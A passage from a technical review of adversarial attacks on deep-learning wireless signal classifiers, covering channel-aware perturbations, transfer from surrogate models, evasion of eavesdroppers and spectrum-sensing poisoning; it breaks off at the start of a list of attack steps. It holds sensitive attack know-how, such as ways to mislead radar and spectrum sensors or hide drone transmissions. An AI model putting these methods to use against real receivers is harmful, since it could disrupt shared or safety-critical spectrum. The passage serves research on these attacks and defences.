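*Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, 2020) compares several ways to correct for a channel that the attacker knows exactly. The attacker also knows the network and the receiver's input, but can transmit only a limited amount of energy.

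The obvious correction is to invert the channel. The attacker computes the perturbation r that the network should receive and sends δ<sub>k</sub> = r<sub>k</sub> / h<sub>k</sub>, scaled to the energy limit. The received perturbation has exactly the intended shape, but it may be very weak because the attacker uses most of the energy on the samples that the channel weakens most.

The linear estimate leads to a better use of the energy. Let H multiply each sample by its channel value, and H* by the complex conjugate of that value, which has the same length and the opposite angle. Then

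(Hδ)·g = δ·(H*g).

By the same argument as for FGM, the attacker should send δ along H*g. The channel then rotates every sample back to its intended phase, and the samples with good reception carry most of the energy. Kim and colleagues call this the maximum received perturbation power (MRPP) attack.

Suppose a signal has two samples with channel gains of 1 and 0.1, the loss has a slope of 1 with respect to each received sample, and the transmitted energy is 1. Channel inversion then raises the loss by about 0.2, and the MRPP attack raises it by about 1. Correcting only the phases and dividing the energy equally would raise it by about 0.78, so inverting the gains can be worse than not correcting them at all.

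A further method minimizes the squared difference between the desired perturbation and the one that arrives, subject to the energy limit. Its solution is

δ<sub>k</sub> = γ h<sub>k</sub>* r<sub>k</sub> / (|h<sub>k</sub>|² + λ),

where the energy limit determines λ, and the attacker finds the best γ by trial. With a very small λ this is channel inversion. With a large λ it approaches the MRPP attack.

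Kim and colleagues tested these attacks on VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a at an SNR of 10 dB. Their simulated channel combined path loss typical of a city, random obstruction and Rayleigh fading, a standard model for many echoes without a direct path. Sadeghi and Larsson's attack, which ignores the channel, had little effect at low perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNRs). Inversion did worse than the targeted MRPP attack, and an untargeted MRPP attack did best at most power levels. Like projected gradient descent (PGD), the untargeted attack takes several small steps, and the attacker then transmits their sum. Kim and colleagues attribute its lead to its freedom to choose any direction, since a targeted attack can choose among only ten wrong modulations. They plot accuracy against PNR without listing values, so the ranking of the attacks is clearer than the size of the gaps between them.

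It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the channel exactly. A transmitter usually learns its channel from the receiver's reports, or by listening when the receiver transmits. The attacker can do neither if its target is an eavesdropper that does not transmit.

### Knowing only the channel's statistics

The attacker may still know what kind of environment the receiver is in, and therefore how the channel varies on average. Kim and colleagues then draw many random channels from the assumed distribution, compute a perturbation for each, and take the first principal component of those perturbations, much as Sadeghi and Larsson did with gradients. For an attacker who knows the channel but not the signal, Kim and colleagues do the same calculation with recorded signals in place of random channels.

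An attacker with the exact channel and 40 recorded signals did better than one who knew the exact signal but only the channel's distribution. One version of the attack combined the 40 perturbations using a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs it. This version also beat channel inversion, which requires knowing both the channel and the signal. The cosine factor may explain why knowing the channel mattered more than knowing the signal. A perturbation with the wrong phase may have no effect or the opposite of the intended one, whereas a universal perturbation is only imperfectly matched to each signal.

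Another drawback of a single universal perturbation is that the receiver can learn to recognize and remove it. Sinha and Soysal (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Wireless Signal Classifiers using CDI-aware GANs*, therefore trained a generator network to produce a new perturbation for every transmission. During training, one discriminator network pushes the received perturbation to resemble Gaussian noise, and another pushes it to resemble an FGM perturbation that has not passed through a channel. The attacker knows the classifier, its training data and the channel's distribution. In simulation, this method needed about 3 dB less PNR (half the power) than Kim and colleagues' method for the same classifier accuracy.

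Sinha and Soysal measure PNR at the receiver, so the attacker must transmit extra power to make up for path loss. If the path loss is 60 dB, it must transmit a million times the power that arrives. An attacker without the classifier's weights must also deal with another channel, the one to its own location, because it has to train a surrogate model on signals recorded there. *Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) studies this problem.

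### One perturbation for several receivers

A radio transmission reaches each receiver in range through a different channel. If the attacker corrects for one receiver's phase, the perturbation arrives at another with an effectively random phase.

Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers and found that a perturbation designed for the first had no effect on the second. The receivers had different channels, and their classifiers had the same architecture but different training data. The channel was probably the main difference, because in another of their tests, an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics did about as well with a differently trained copy of the network as with the network itself.

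Some attackers want to mislead all the receivers at once, for example when several sensors at different places jointly authenticate a user. One option is to compute a perturbation for each receiver and transmit the weighted sum. Kim and colleagues found it better at every PNR to combine the gradients before choosing a target. For receivers i = 1 to m, the attacker moves against

w<sub>1</sub> H<sub>1</sub>* g<sub>1</sub> + … + w<sub>m</sub> H<sub>m</sub>* g<sub>m</sub>,

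where g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient of receiver i's loss for a chosen label. It tries every wrong label and keeps the one that misleads the most receivers. Equal weights worked best when both channels had the same statistics. When the fading in one channel had twice the variance of the other, the best weights were one-third for that channel and two-thirds for the weaker one.

Under the linear estimate, if the ideal direction vectors for m receivers are equally long and unrelated, the combined perturbation has only 1/√m of its length along each of them. Misleading all m receivers then takes roughly m times the power needed to mislead one. Sending a separate perturbation to each receiver in turn would also take more energy and more time.

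### Several antennas

An attacker with several antennas has several channels to the same receiver. Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) tested whether this helps when the total power stays the same, in *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers*. Splitting the power equally among independent single-antenna attackers did not help. For one attacker with two antennas, putting more power on the weaker channel worked worse than using a single antenna, putting more on the stronger channel worked about as well, and using only the better antenna for the whole input worked slightly better.

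Transmitting each sample from the antenna with the largest channel gain worked much better. Adding more antennas improved the attack further, although the benefit shrank at high PNRs. Correlation between the two antennas' channels weakened the attack only slightly.

This ranking supports only limited conclusions because the study's method depends on channel gains that vary from sample to sample within one input. At a million samples per second, an input of 128 samples lasts 128 microseconds. A vehicle moving at 30 meters per second travels less than 4 millimeters in that time, a small fraction of the wavelength at most frequencies in use. The gains would hardly change, so choosing an antenna for each sample would be nearly the same as choosing one for the whole input.

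The other detail is that the attack that favors the stronger channel can transmit below the power limit, because the printed algorithm makes the antenna weights add up to one in amplitude. With two equally good antennas, each transmits half the amplitude and thus a quarter of the power, so the pair uses only half the allowed power. At the receiver, their signals add up to the amplitude one antenna would produce alone. If the pair used all the allowed power, the combined signal would be 3 dB stronger. Two antennas that transmit together may therefore be more useful than the published comparison suggests.

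A friendly jammer can use the same technique. The dissertation *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* describes a multi-antenna jammer that transmits at the same time as its ally. An eavesdropper's classifier then has a high probability of classifying the combined signal as noise, while the bit error rate at the intended receiver rises only slightly.

### A transmitter that perturbs its own signal

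A transmitter hiding from an eavesdropper's classifier avoids much of this problem because its signal and perturbation leave the same antenna and cross the same channel. The eavesdropper records c<sub>k</sub>(s<sub>k</sub> + δ<sub>k</sub>) + n<sub>k</sub>. Path loss doesn't change the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), and the channel rotates the signal and perturbation by the same angle. If the classifier responded identically to rotated and unrotated signals, its gradient would rotate too, and the attack would remain just as effective.

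Flowers and colleagues measured how far actual networks depart from this ideal. They generated BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK and 16QAM signals and cut them into blocks of the network's input length. They added an FGSM perturbation to each block, rejoined the blocks, and sent the result through a simulated channel to the eavesdropper's classifier and an ordinary demodulator. The transmitter knew every weight of the classifier but not where the eavesdropper was.

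Noise sometimes helped the eavesdropper by weakening the attack. Flowers and colleagues took one BPSK signal with a perturbation at a PSR of −10 dB, which the network misclassified without noise, and added fresh noise 1,000 times at each noise level. At an SNR of 17 dB, the network classified the signal correctly in at least a quarter of the trials, and once the noise had about half the perturbation's power, the network was right on average. A QPSK signal became unstable at similar noise levels but did not return to the correct label, and single 8PSK and 16QAM signals were not sensitive to noise in this way. In larger tests, noise weakened the attack on three of the four modulations. With BPSK at a PSR of −8 dB, an eavesdropper with very clear reception was wrong nearly every time, while one at an SNR of 10 dB recognized 20% of the signals.

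An eavesdropper also has to estimate the signal's center frequency, and any error makes the recorded signal rotate steadily. Flowers and colleagues tested this on a network that they had trained to tolerate errors of up to 1% of the sample rate, and its accuracy on unperturbed signals held up within that range. But an error of only 0.1%, the smallest they tried, raised accuracy on perturbed signals by about ten points, at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB. Over 128 samples, a 0.1% error rotates the signal by 46 degrees. The network had learned to give rotated signals the same label, but the rotation evidently made the perturbation less effective.

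The attack also depends on timing, even though the signal and perturbation stay aligned with each other. The transmitter computes each perturbation for a particular block of 128 samples, but the eavesdropper may start its block a few samples later. At a PSR of −12 dB, a shift of four samples, or half a symbol, restored about 20 points of accuracy. Shifts longer than one symbol did not weaken the attack significantly further, and shifts hardly affected the classification of unperturbed signals. Flowers and colleagues consider such shifts nearly certain in practice, because an energy detector detects the start of a transmission late and many systems classify overlapping or widely spaced blocks.

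The transmitter can prepare for these errors by averaging the gradient over random shifts, rotations and noise. Flowers and colleagues did not test this, so their results are for perturbations designed without accounting for the channel.

### The price in bit errors

The intended receiver also picks up the perturbation, and how much it can tolerate depends mainly on the distance between constellation points. If the average symbol energy is 1, a perturbation can displace a received point by roughly the square root of the PSR, expressed as a ratio rather than in decibels. A displacement of more than half the distance between neighboring points can cause errors even without noise. The table compares this rough estimate with measurements by Flowers and colleagues.

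| Modulation | Half the distance between nearest points | PSR at which errors should begin without noise | Measured effect on the intended receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 1.00 | 0 dB | About 2 dB more power keeps the bit error rate unchanged at a PSR of −8 dB, and about 4 dB at −4 dB |
| QPSK | 0.71 | −3 dB | About 4 dB more power, with the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | −8.3 dB | Errors without noise at −8 dB and above |
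| 16QAM | 0.32 | −10 dB | Errors without noise at −8 dB and above; 16% of bits wrong at −4 dB and 25% at 0 dB |

With BPSK at high SNRs, a perturbation at −4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to about zero with no noticeable increase in bit errors. At an SNR of 10 dB, the transmitter had to increase its power. An increase of 2 dB is 58% more power, and 4 dB is two and a half times the power. BPSK also has an advantage because its receiver uses only the I component, while FGSM puts half of its energy into Q, where it can mislead the classifier without disturbing the message. However, that half is easy to see in a plot of the samples, where it appears as a box-shaped wave in a component that should be nearly empty.

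For 8PSK, unless the eavesdropper's reception was already poor, pushing its accuracy below 20% would require an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits and so lowers the data rate. For 16QAM, the eavesdropper was more accurate under strong perturbations than with no perturbation at the same bit error rate, so a transmitter willing to accept that many errors would hide better by lowering its power.

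Weaker perturbations are more useful for 16QAM. One 16QAM signal fooled the network at a PSR of about −30 dB, far below the level at which bit errors begin. But noise easily spoils a perturbation this weak, so the attack works best against an eavesdropper with clear reception, such as one near the transmitter. If the eavesdropper is farther away, Flowers and colleagues recommend lower transmit power or an antenna that directs less energy toward the eavesdropper.

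### Tests with actual radios

All of these results come from simulated channels. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications Deep Neural Networks* (Sandler, Relich and colleagues, 2022) describes sending perturbed signals between two software-defined radios at 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. The radios were 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 meters) apart with a clear line of sight, and one more test at 16 feet had no line of sight. The classifier was a ResNet that used 1,024 samples at a time to distinguish the 24 modulations in the RadioML data. Its accuracy averaged 82.5% at SNRs above 10 dB.

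At 10 million samples per second, one input lasts about a tenth of a millisecond. This is too short to compute the 50 steps of PGD that the researchers ran for each input in their offline tests, so they used universal perturbations, which the transmitter only has to add to the signal. They computed a separate one for each modulation, since a transmitter trying to evade the classifier knows its own modulation and rarely changes it.

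These class-specific perturbations lowered accuracy more than fully universal ones in simulation, and at low power even more than PGD. The comparison with PGD is suspicious, because an attacker who tailors the perturbation to each signal could always choose the class-specific one, so a well-tuned PGD attack should never be weaker. The universal perturbations could not impose a label of the attacker's choice, since they drove most signals toward one or two modulations, mainly a form of AM. When Sandler and colleagues added enough noise after the perturbation, both universal types lost all effect, while PGD still worked with noise as strong as the perturbation.

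The perturbations worked over the air only if the researchers rotated the example signals by random angles when computing the perturbations, as the effect of phase in the channel equation would suggest. With this change, the attack still worked well after transmission. Moving from simulation to transmission over 4 feet lowered accuracy by 5.4% for unperturbed signals and by 3.7% for perturbed ones. The researchers attribute these drops to training the classifier only on simulated data. Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 feet reduced the received power by 11.8 dB but changed accuracy by less than 1%. The greater distance was not a hard test, because the signal and perturbation weakened together and the original signals were strong and nearly free of noise.

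RadioML does not include the transmitted bits, so Sandler and colleagues made a second dataset of 16 digital modulations to measure decoding errors. With the perturbation at a PSR of −14 dB, the average bit error rate was less than one percentage point higher than with Gaussian noise of equal power. Neither this noise nor the same perturbation with its samples shuffled had much effect on the classifier. The comparison leaves out the errors that both the perturbation and the noise cause by adding power. A percentage point is also a lot for a link meant to get fewer than one bit in a thousand wrong. However, their decoder was simpler than a modern receiver, which would handle the channel better.

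In the last experiment, one radio broadcast the perturbation while the other sent and received the signals through separate antennas. Random delays kept the perturbation and the signal out of sync. The attack was only moderately weaker than when both came from the same device. Sandler and colleagues suggest that one well-equipped drone could hide a whole swarm this way, including drones whose radios cannot alter their signals.

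Such a drone would face harder conditions than the laboratory radios did. In the experiments, the attacker had the classifier's exact weights, all distances fit within a single room, and a cable joined the two radios' clocks to prevent any frequency offset. The smallest offset in Flowers and colleagues' study had weakened their attack by about ten points. Without the cable, clocks that differed by two parts in a million would put the radios 10 kHz apart at 5 GHz, or 0.1% of the sample rate. Over 1,024 samples, the perturbation would make a full turn relative to the signal. An attacker could include such rotations when computing the perturbation, as Sandler and colleagues did with fixed rotations, but they did not study frequency offsets.

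*Low-Interception Waveform* (2022) also reports a hardware experiment. The paper describes a waveform designed to hide its modulation from third parties while remaining readable to the intended receiver. Small perturbations reduced a leading classifier's accuracy to about 15%.

A more recent study, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), used commercial devices but did not transmit the perturbation. It attacked networks that recognize individual transmitters by small flaws in their hardware. Ma and colleagues used a software-defined radio to record ten devices that use LoRa, a low-power protocol for sensors. A universal perturbation computed with almost no knowledge of the target system caused it to misidentify 81.7% of the packets. To represent the worst case, they added the perturbation digitally at the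 classifier's input, after the signals had crossed a real channel.

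## Transfer of attacks between models, receivers and locations

Attackers seldom have the target network's weights, so they usually compute a perturbation on a surrogate model trained for the same task. They rely on transfer, meaning that the same perturbation also misleads the target.

A surrogate model can differ from its target in architecture, training data, signal representation (for example, a spectrum instead of IQ samples), and the channel and receiver hardware its signals passed through. Published results on transfer seem to contradict one another, largely because each study changed only some of these factors.

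### Training a surrogate

The attacker needs recorded signals and their labels. For modulation classification, the attacker can generate signals or use a public dataset. Other tasks have other sources of labels. *Transfer-based Adversarial Poisoning Attacks for Online (MIMO-)Deep Receivers* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who records pilots, the known symbols that a transmitter sends so that receivers can adjust to the channel. Because the pilot pattern is fixed, the attacker can collect labeled examples by listening. Ma and colleagues describe an attacker who buys devices that use the same protocol as the target's and records their signals.

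Attacks can transfer without the attacker querying the target. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) trained targets on 5,900 images of handwritten digits and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, and never used the target to label the surrogate's data. Their attacker knows what kind of input the target takes, such as pixels, but someone attacking a radio may have to guess even that.

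### Why perturbations transfer

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ that of the surrogate's, both with respect to the input. An attacker using the fast gradient method (FGM) on the surrogate sends r = ε ĝ / ‖ĝ‖₂. By the linear estimate, the target's loss rises by

r·g = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. With the target's own gradient, the rise would be ε ‖g‖₂. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that survives the transfer, and Demontis and colleagues call it gradient alignment. At an angle of 60 degrees, half the effect survives, and the attacker needs four times the power (6 dB more) to make up for it. A surrogate that had learned nothing in common with the target would be no more useful than random noise, whose cosine is typically about 1/16.

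The length of g depends only on the target. A target whose loss changes steeply with its input is vulnerable to attacks computed on any reasonably aligned surrogate. The power needed to mislead a target can vary greatly between targets. In Ma and colleagues' fingerprinting tests, where the attacker knew the network, a universal perturbation at a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −40 dB misled an LSTM about 80% of the time. A convolutional network needed about −16 dB, roughly 250 times the power, for a similar error rate.

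Transfer also depends on how much the surrogate's loss varies with the sample of data used to train it. A complex surrogate's loss may have many small peaks. Repeated gradient steps can climb a peak that the target's loss doesn't have, and that would disappear if the surrogate were trained on other examples. Demontis and colleagues found that attacks usually transferred better from simpler surrogates, whose training had discouraged them from fitting every detail of the data. An attacker who knows the target's architecture might therefore still do better with a simpler surrogate.

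For a similar reason, an attacker should use all the permitted power. DeepFool and the bisection search of Sadeghi and Larsson stop just beyond the surrogate's boundary, but the target's boundary may lie a little farther away. Demontis and colleagues instead maximized the surrogate's confidence in the wrong class within the power limit.

### Changing only the architecture

Sadeghi and Larsson tested transfer with a fully connected surrogate that had hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 512 and 128 units. It had about 3 million weights, roughly as many as VT-CNN2, but no convolutional layers. They computed a universal perturbation on the surrogate, shifted it in time by random amounts, and added it to VT-CNN2's inputs. It lowered accuracy nearly as much as a universal perturbation computed on VT-CNN2 itself, so an attacker would not need to know VT-CNN2's weights or architecture, or time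 the perturbation exactly.

However, both networks were trained on RML2016.10a, so they had seen the same modulations with the same simulated distortions, and the comparison did not involve a second receiver. If both had come to depend on peculiarities of the simulator, their gradients would be more alike than those of networks trained on separate recordings. The white-box attack in this comparison was also universal, which is weaker than an attack tailored to each signal.

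Other tests also found that attacks transfer between architectures. *Black-box Adversarial ML Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) reports a 60% drop in performance for both a convolutional network and an LSTM when the attack was generated with another deep network.

*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2025) tested transformers, which cut the input into patches and learn how much weight each patch should give to the others. The target had about 231,000 parameters, and the two surrogates had about 103,000 and 802,000. Each surrogate used its own patch size. The test used 1,000 RadioML signals at a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 10 dB, with perturbations ten times weaker than the noise.

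The undefended target misclassified about 36% of the signals under projected gradient descent (PGD) attacks computed on either surrogate, and about 63% under PGD computed on the target itself. Some of the 36% were not due to the attack, since the target still misclassified about 21% when the transferred perturbations had a tenth of the power. With robust distillation, a training method meant to resist attacks, the error rate under the stronger transferred attack was 20%.

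Transfer was therefore substantial but incomplete, even though the networks were of the same general type and were trained on the same dataset. The method may have understated transfer, because Zhang and colleagues' version of PGD stops as soon as the surrogate misclassifies the input, rather than continuing to increase the surrogate's confidence in the wrong label.

Ma and colleagues compared six networks that identify LoRa devices: two convolutional networks, two LSTMs and two gated recurrent units (GRUs), which resemble LSTMs. They computed a universal perturbation on each network and tried it on all six. When both the source and the target were LSTMs or GRUs, nearly every perturbation misled the target about 90% of the time. This is close to the maximum, because a strong universal perturbation makes the classifier assign packets from all ten devices to the same device, which is correct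 for that device's own packets.

Ma and colleagues attribute the weaker results between other pairs to differences in architecture, but their figures only partly support this. The two convolutional networks differed by two layers, yet perturbations made for one misled the other only 57.4% and 52.3% of the time. A perturbation from one of the GRUs misled both convolutional networks about 87% of the time. Similar architecture evidently did not ensure good transfer, which would be expected if the surrogate's smoothness also matters. The paper gives no PSR for this comparison, so differences in perturbation power may explain part of the pattern.

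### Other recordings, days and devices

In the same study, attacks were almost as effective when the attacker trained the surrogate on separate recordings of the same devices, as long as the surrogate had the right architecture. A universal perturbation computed from one day's signals also worked about as well on packets recorded months later, so the attacker would seldom need to update it.

Ma and colleagues then trained the targets on ten devices that the surrogates had never seen, so the surrogates' decision boundaries had no direct counterpart in the targets. At a PSR of −25 dB, a perturbation from a surrogate that also had a different architecture still caused a GRU to misidentify over 75% of packets. The perturbation probably disturbed features that both networks used to tell LoRa devices apart.

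The most demanding test combined all of these changes with a delay. A real attacker must detect a packet before transmitting, so the perturbation began up to a millisecond after the second of the eight repeated symbols that open a LoRa packet. Each symbol lasts about a millisecond, so the perturbation missed the first two or three. The perturbation came from a GRU trained on the first group of devices, and the target was a convolutional network trained on the second. This attack caused the 81.7% error rate mentioned earlier, at a PSR of −18 dB. Noise at the same PSR caused almost no errors.

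This is strong evidence for transfer across models, days and transmitters, but it doesn't show transfer between receivers, because a single software-defined radio recorded all the signals. The radio was two meters from the transmitters, with a clear line of sight. The attack added the perturbation digitally to a spectrogram designed to remove the effects of the channel.

### Hand-designed features

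If perturbations computed on a network left the older, hand-designed statistics unchanged, a classifier built on them could serve as a fallback.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification*, Usama, Asim and colleagues (2019) computed Carlini-Wagner perturbations on a network with four hidden layers and applied them to eight other classifiers, including a support vector machine, decision trees and a nearest-neighbor method. Accuracy fell for all eight. Every classifier took the same 256 raw numbers as input, from the digital signals in RML2016.10a, so the test does not show whether the perturbations transfer to classifiers that use hand-designed features.

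Some learning methods may also be more vulnerable than others. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, found that neural networks and nearest-neighbor classifiers resisted perturbations from other kinds of model better than support vector machines and decision trees did. Usama and colleagues' nearest-neighbor classifier did not show this advantage.

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* offers a way to think about features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) considers classifiers of the form

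f(x) = w·φ(x) + b,

where φ turns the input into features and w weights them. Suppose a perturbation moves the input from the average of one class toward that of another. If φ turns this movement into a similar one between the class averages in feature space, and w points along the line between those averages, the perturbation transfers. If φ does not preserve the direction, it may not. The paper constructs a task on which perturbations fail to transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier.

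The closest radio test is *Automatic modulation classification*, a 2026 master's thesis from North-West University. It applied perturbations computed on a neural network to three older kinds of classifier in simulated Gaussian noise. The first compared cumulants, statistics that describe the shape of a signal's distribution, with those of known examples. The second tested which modulation made the received samples most likely, and the third searched for clusters of constellation points. FGM and PGD greatly reduced the neural network's accuracy but did not significantly change the accuracy of the other three classifiers.

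Simple mathematics suggests why cumulants might resist. They are built from averages such as that of |x<sub>k</sub>|⁴ over N samples. A small perturbation r<sub>k</sub> changes this average by approximately

(4/N) Σ |x<sub>k</sub>|² Re(x<sub>k</sub>* r<sub>k</sub>),

where Re takes the real part and x<sub>k</sub>* is the complex conjugate of x<sub>k</sub>. The terms add up only if the perturbation consistently strengthens or weakens the signal. Otherwise they largely cancel. A neural network may react to many other patterns that leave this average almost unchanged.

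DeepFool, however, significantly reduced the accuracy of all the thesis's classifiers. This is unexpected, because DeepFool is designed to stop just past the network's decision boundary, so its perturbations should transfer poorly. But it has no fixed power limit and may have needed strong perturbations for signals that the network classified confidently. Much of the accuracy loss could then be due to ordinary interference. Testing the classifiers with equally strong noise would show whether it was.

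Hand-designed features offered no such protection for images. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) reports that FGSM and PGD perturbations from a neural network lowered the accuracy of classifiers based on histograms of oriented gradients, which count the directions of edges in small regions of an image. Accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value. These features depend on differences between neighboring pixels, which such perturbations alter directly, whereas cumulants average over a whole signal. The choice of feature therefore matters more than whether a person designed it. An attacker who knows the features can target them in either case, so resistance to transferred perturbations does not guarantee resistance to attacks designed for those features.

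### A surrogate trained at another location

*Channel Effects on Surrogate Models of Adversarial Attacks against Wireless Signal Classifiers*, another simulation study by Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues, examines how much an attack weakens when the attacker trains its surrogate model on signals received at its own location.

In a setup studied by Kim and colleagues, an emitter sends a QPSK signal. A sensor uses a small convolutional network to label 16 IQ samples at a time as "signal" or "noise", and transmits if the label is "noise". The attacker trains its own network on what it receives from the emitter, and infers the labels from whether the sensor transmits. Kim and colleagues assume that these inferred labels are always correct. The attacker then tries to make the sensor label an occupied band as noise, so that the sensor transmits over the emitter's signal. The opposite error is easier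 to cause because any interference can make an empty band look busy.

The emitter-to-sensor distance is 1 in every layout, and the attacker takes seven positions. The last column of the table is calculated from the study's path-loss formula and leaves out random obstruction and fading.

| Position | Distance to emitter | Distance to sensor | Emitter's signal at the attacker, relative to the sensor |
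|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +16 dB |
| A2 | 0.5 | 1 | +16 dB |
| A3 | 0.5 | 1.12 | +16 dB |
| A4 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +16 dB |
| A5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 dB |
| A6 | 1.12 | 0.5 | −2.6 dB |
| A7 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −9.5 dB |

From A1 to A4, the surrogate stays the same but the path to the sensor gets longer, and the attacker needed more power to get its best result. At A1, A5, A6 and A7, the path to the sensor stays the same but the surrogate changes. The attacker's highest success rate fell steadily as the attacker moved away from the emitter. Adding hidden layers to the surrogate made a negligible difference.

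At A5, the attacker's training signals had the same distribution as the sensor's. The attack still worked better from A1, where the emitter's signal was much stronger, apparently because clearer training signals produced a better surrogate.

At every position, success rose with power up to a point and then fell. To make the band look empty, the perturbation has to cancel the emitter's signal. Suppose that signal has power 1 at the sensor, and the perturbation arrives with a times its amplitude, at an angle θ from its exact opposite. The remaining power is

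1 − 2a cos θ + a².

With perfect aim (θ = 0), a = 1 cancels the signal completely, but a = 2 leaves as much power as there was without an attack. If the aim is off by 60 degrees, the best amplitude is a = 0.5, which still leaves 75% of the power. At a = 1, the attack no longer reduces the power at all. A poor surrogate therefore weakens the best possible attack and lowers the power at which the attacker can achieve it, and beyond that power the perturbation itself looks like a signal.

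An attacker with the sensor's exact network could find the right power by bisection, and its success leveled off instead of falling. An attacker with only a surrogate did worse using bisection than always transmitting at full power. The surrogate changed its label at a different power from the sensor, so bisection settled on the wrong power.

In most of these tests, the attacker also knew the exact samples at the sensor and its own channel to the sensor. Such an attacker could transmit the inverse of the received signal, so it hardly needs a neural network. In a more realistic version, the attacker used its own received samples instead of the sensor's. Success was lower overall and declined as power increased.

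### Transfer between separate receivers

Together, these findings suggest that a surrogate's architecture matters less than whether its training signals resemble the target's. Sadeghi and Larsson changed the architecture but kept the same data, and transfer was nearly complete. Kim and colleagues also found that changing the architecture mattered little, but that changing the location mattered a great deal. Ma and colleagues changed almost everything except the receiver, and the attack still worked.

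It is less certain how much location would matter for modulation classifiers. Kim and colleagues' sensor relies on received power, which changes quickly with distance. Many modulation classifiers scale every input to the same power and are trained on many random channels, so two of them in different places may be more alike than two sensors. Universal perturbations also don't have to cancel one particular signal. But scaling doesn't remove echoes or differences in hardware, and the perturbation must still arrive with a suitable phase. In Kim and colleagues' earlier simulation, a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on another receiver.

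De Vrieze and colleagues found that changing the type of radio lowered accuracy on their office recordings even without an attack, but they did not test whether perturbations transfer between those radios.

Yuan and Sahay (2025), in *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting*, came closer to a test with two receivers. Their classifiers used Wi-Fi recordings to decide whether a transmitter belonged to a trusted group. To mislead an eavesdropper, a transmitter computed perturbations using its intended receiver's network as the surrogate. The two networks trained on separate sets of 28,334 signals each, and the test signals came from a later day.

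The receiver's network was about 88% accurate without perturbations. An eavesdropper that took no precautions fell to 30% accuracy under FGSM and 20% under PGD, although one that used a time-frequency representation lost far less. Guessing between the two classes would be 50% accurate, so the perturbations were pushing signals into the wrong class. However, the paper describes the eavesdropper both as a physically separate radio and as a simulated copy placed next to the receiver. The researchers also added the perturbations to existing recordings, so the perturbations never crossed a real channel. The result is therefore better evidence of transfer between separately trained networks than of transfer between locations.

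Sandler and colleagues transmitted perturbations between real radios, but computed them with the classifier's exact weights. No published experiment seems to combine over-the-air transmission with a surrogate model. Such an experiment would need an attacker who records signals with its own radio at its own location, trains a surrogate on them, and transmits the perturbation to a different model of receiver somewhere else. The target's network should be trained only on that receiver's recordings. Comparing the result with a white-box perturbation and with noise, both at the same received power, would separate the effectiveness lost to the surrogate from that lost to the channel. Repeating the test with the attacker's recording antenna beside the target's would show how much of the surrogate's loss comes from location and how much from hardware.

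## Attacks on spectrum sensing

A spectrum sensor can make only two kinds of error, whereas a modulation classifier can confuse many pairs of labels. *Spectrum Data Poisoning with Adversarial Deep Learning* (Shi, Erpek and colleagues, 2019) calls mistaking a busy channel for idle a misdetection, and mistaking an idle channel for busy a false alarm. A misdetection leads the secondary user to transmit over the primary user, and both may lose data, while a false alarm leaves the band unused because the secondary user stays silent.

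The simplest sensor, an energy detector, adds up the energy of N samples and reports a busy channel if

|y<sub>1</sub>|² + |y<sub>2</sub>|² + … + |y<sub>N</sub>|² ≥ λ.

A higher threshold λ causes fewer false alarms but more misdetections, which regulators care about most. *Radar Detection in the CBRS Band* (Baduwal and Paudel, 2026) describes the rules for a band around 3.5 GHz that commercial networks in the United States share with Navy radars. Sensors near the coast must detect a radar with at least 99% probability within 60 seconds, even when its signal is very weak, and nearby networks must then stop or adjust their transmissions. The radar pulses last only microseconds and may overlap with mobile-phone signals, so researchers have turned to neural networks to detect them.

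An attacker who can only transmit will find false alarms easier to cause than misdetections, which require canceling the primary user's signal. The same was true of Kim and colleagues' simulated sensors. An attacker who wants misdetections may do better by corrupting the sensor's training data or controlling some of the sensors.

Two attacks on spectrum sensing predate the use of neural networks. In primary user emulation, the attacker imitates the primary user's signal so that secondary users leave the band. In spectrum sensing data falsification, also called a Byzantine attack, some sensors in a group send false reports to the device that combines the group's reports. Newer attacks also exploit a learned model, either the victim's or one that the attacker trains to predict the victim's behavior.

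### Transmitting during the sensing period

In *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks*, Sagduyu, Shi and Erpek (2019) simulated four radios at the corners of a square: a background transmitter acting as the primary user, a second transmitter that tries to use the channel when the primary user is idle, the second transmitter's receiver, and the attacker. The second transmitter listens for the first 10% of each time slot. If the channel seems idle, it sends data for nearly all the rest of the slot, and the receiver returns a short acknowledgement at the end if the data arrived.

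The transmitter uses a small neural network to decide whether to transmit, based on its ten latest power measurements. The history helps because the background transmitter, once active, keeps transmitting until its queue is empty. In a test of 500 slots, 96 were idle. The transmitter recognized all of them and transmitted successfully in 95, and it wrongly transmitted in 2 of the 404 busy slots. Sagduyu and colleagues define normalized throughput as the number of successful transmissions divided by the number of idle slots, here 95/96 = 98.96%.

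The attack has three steps:

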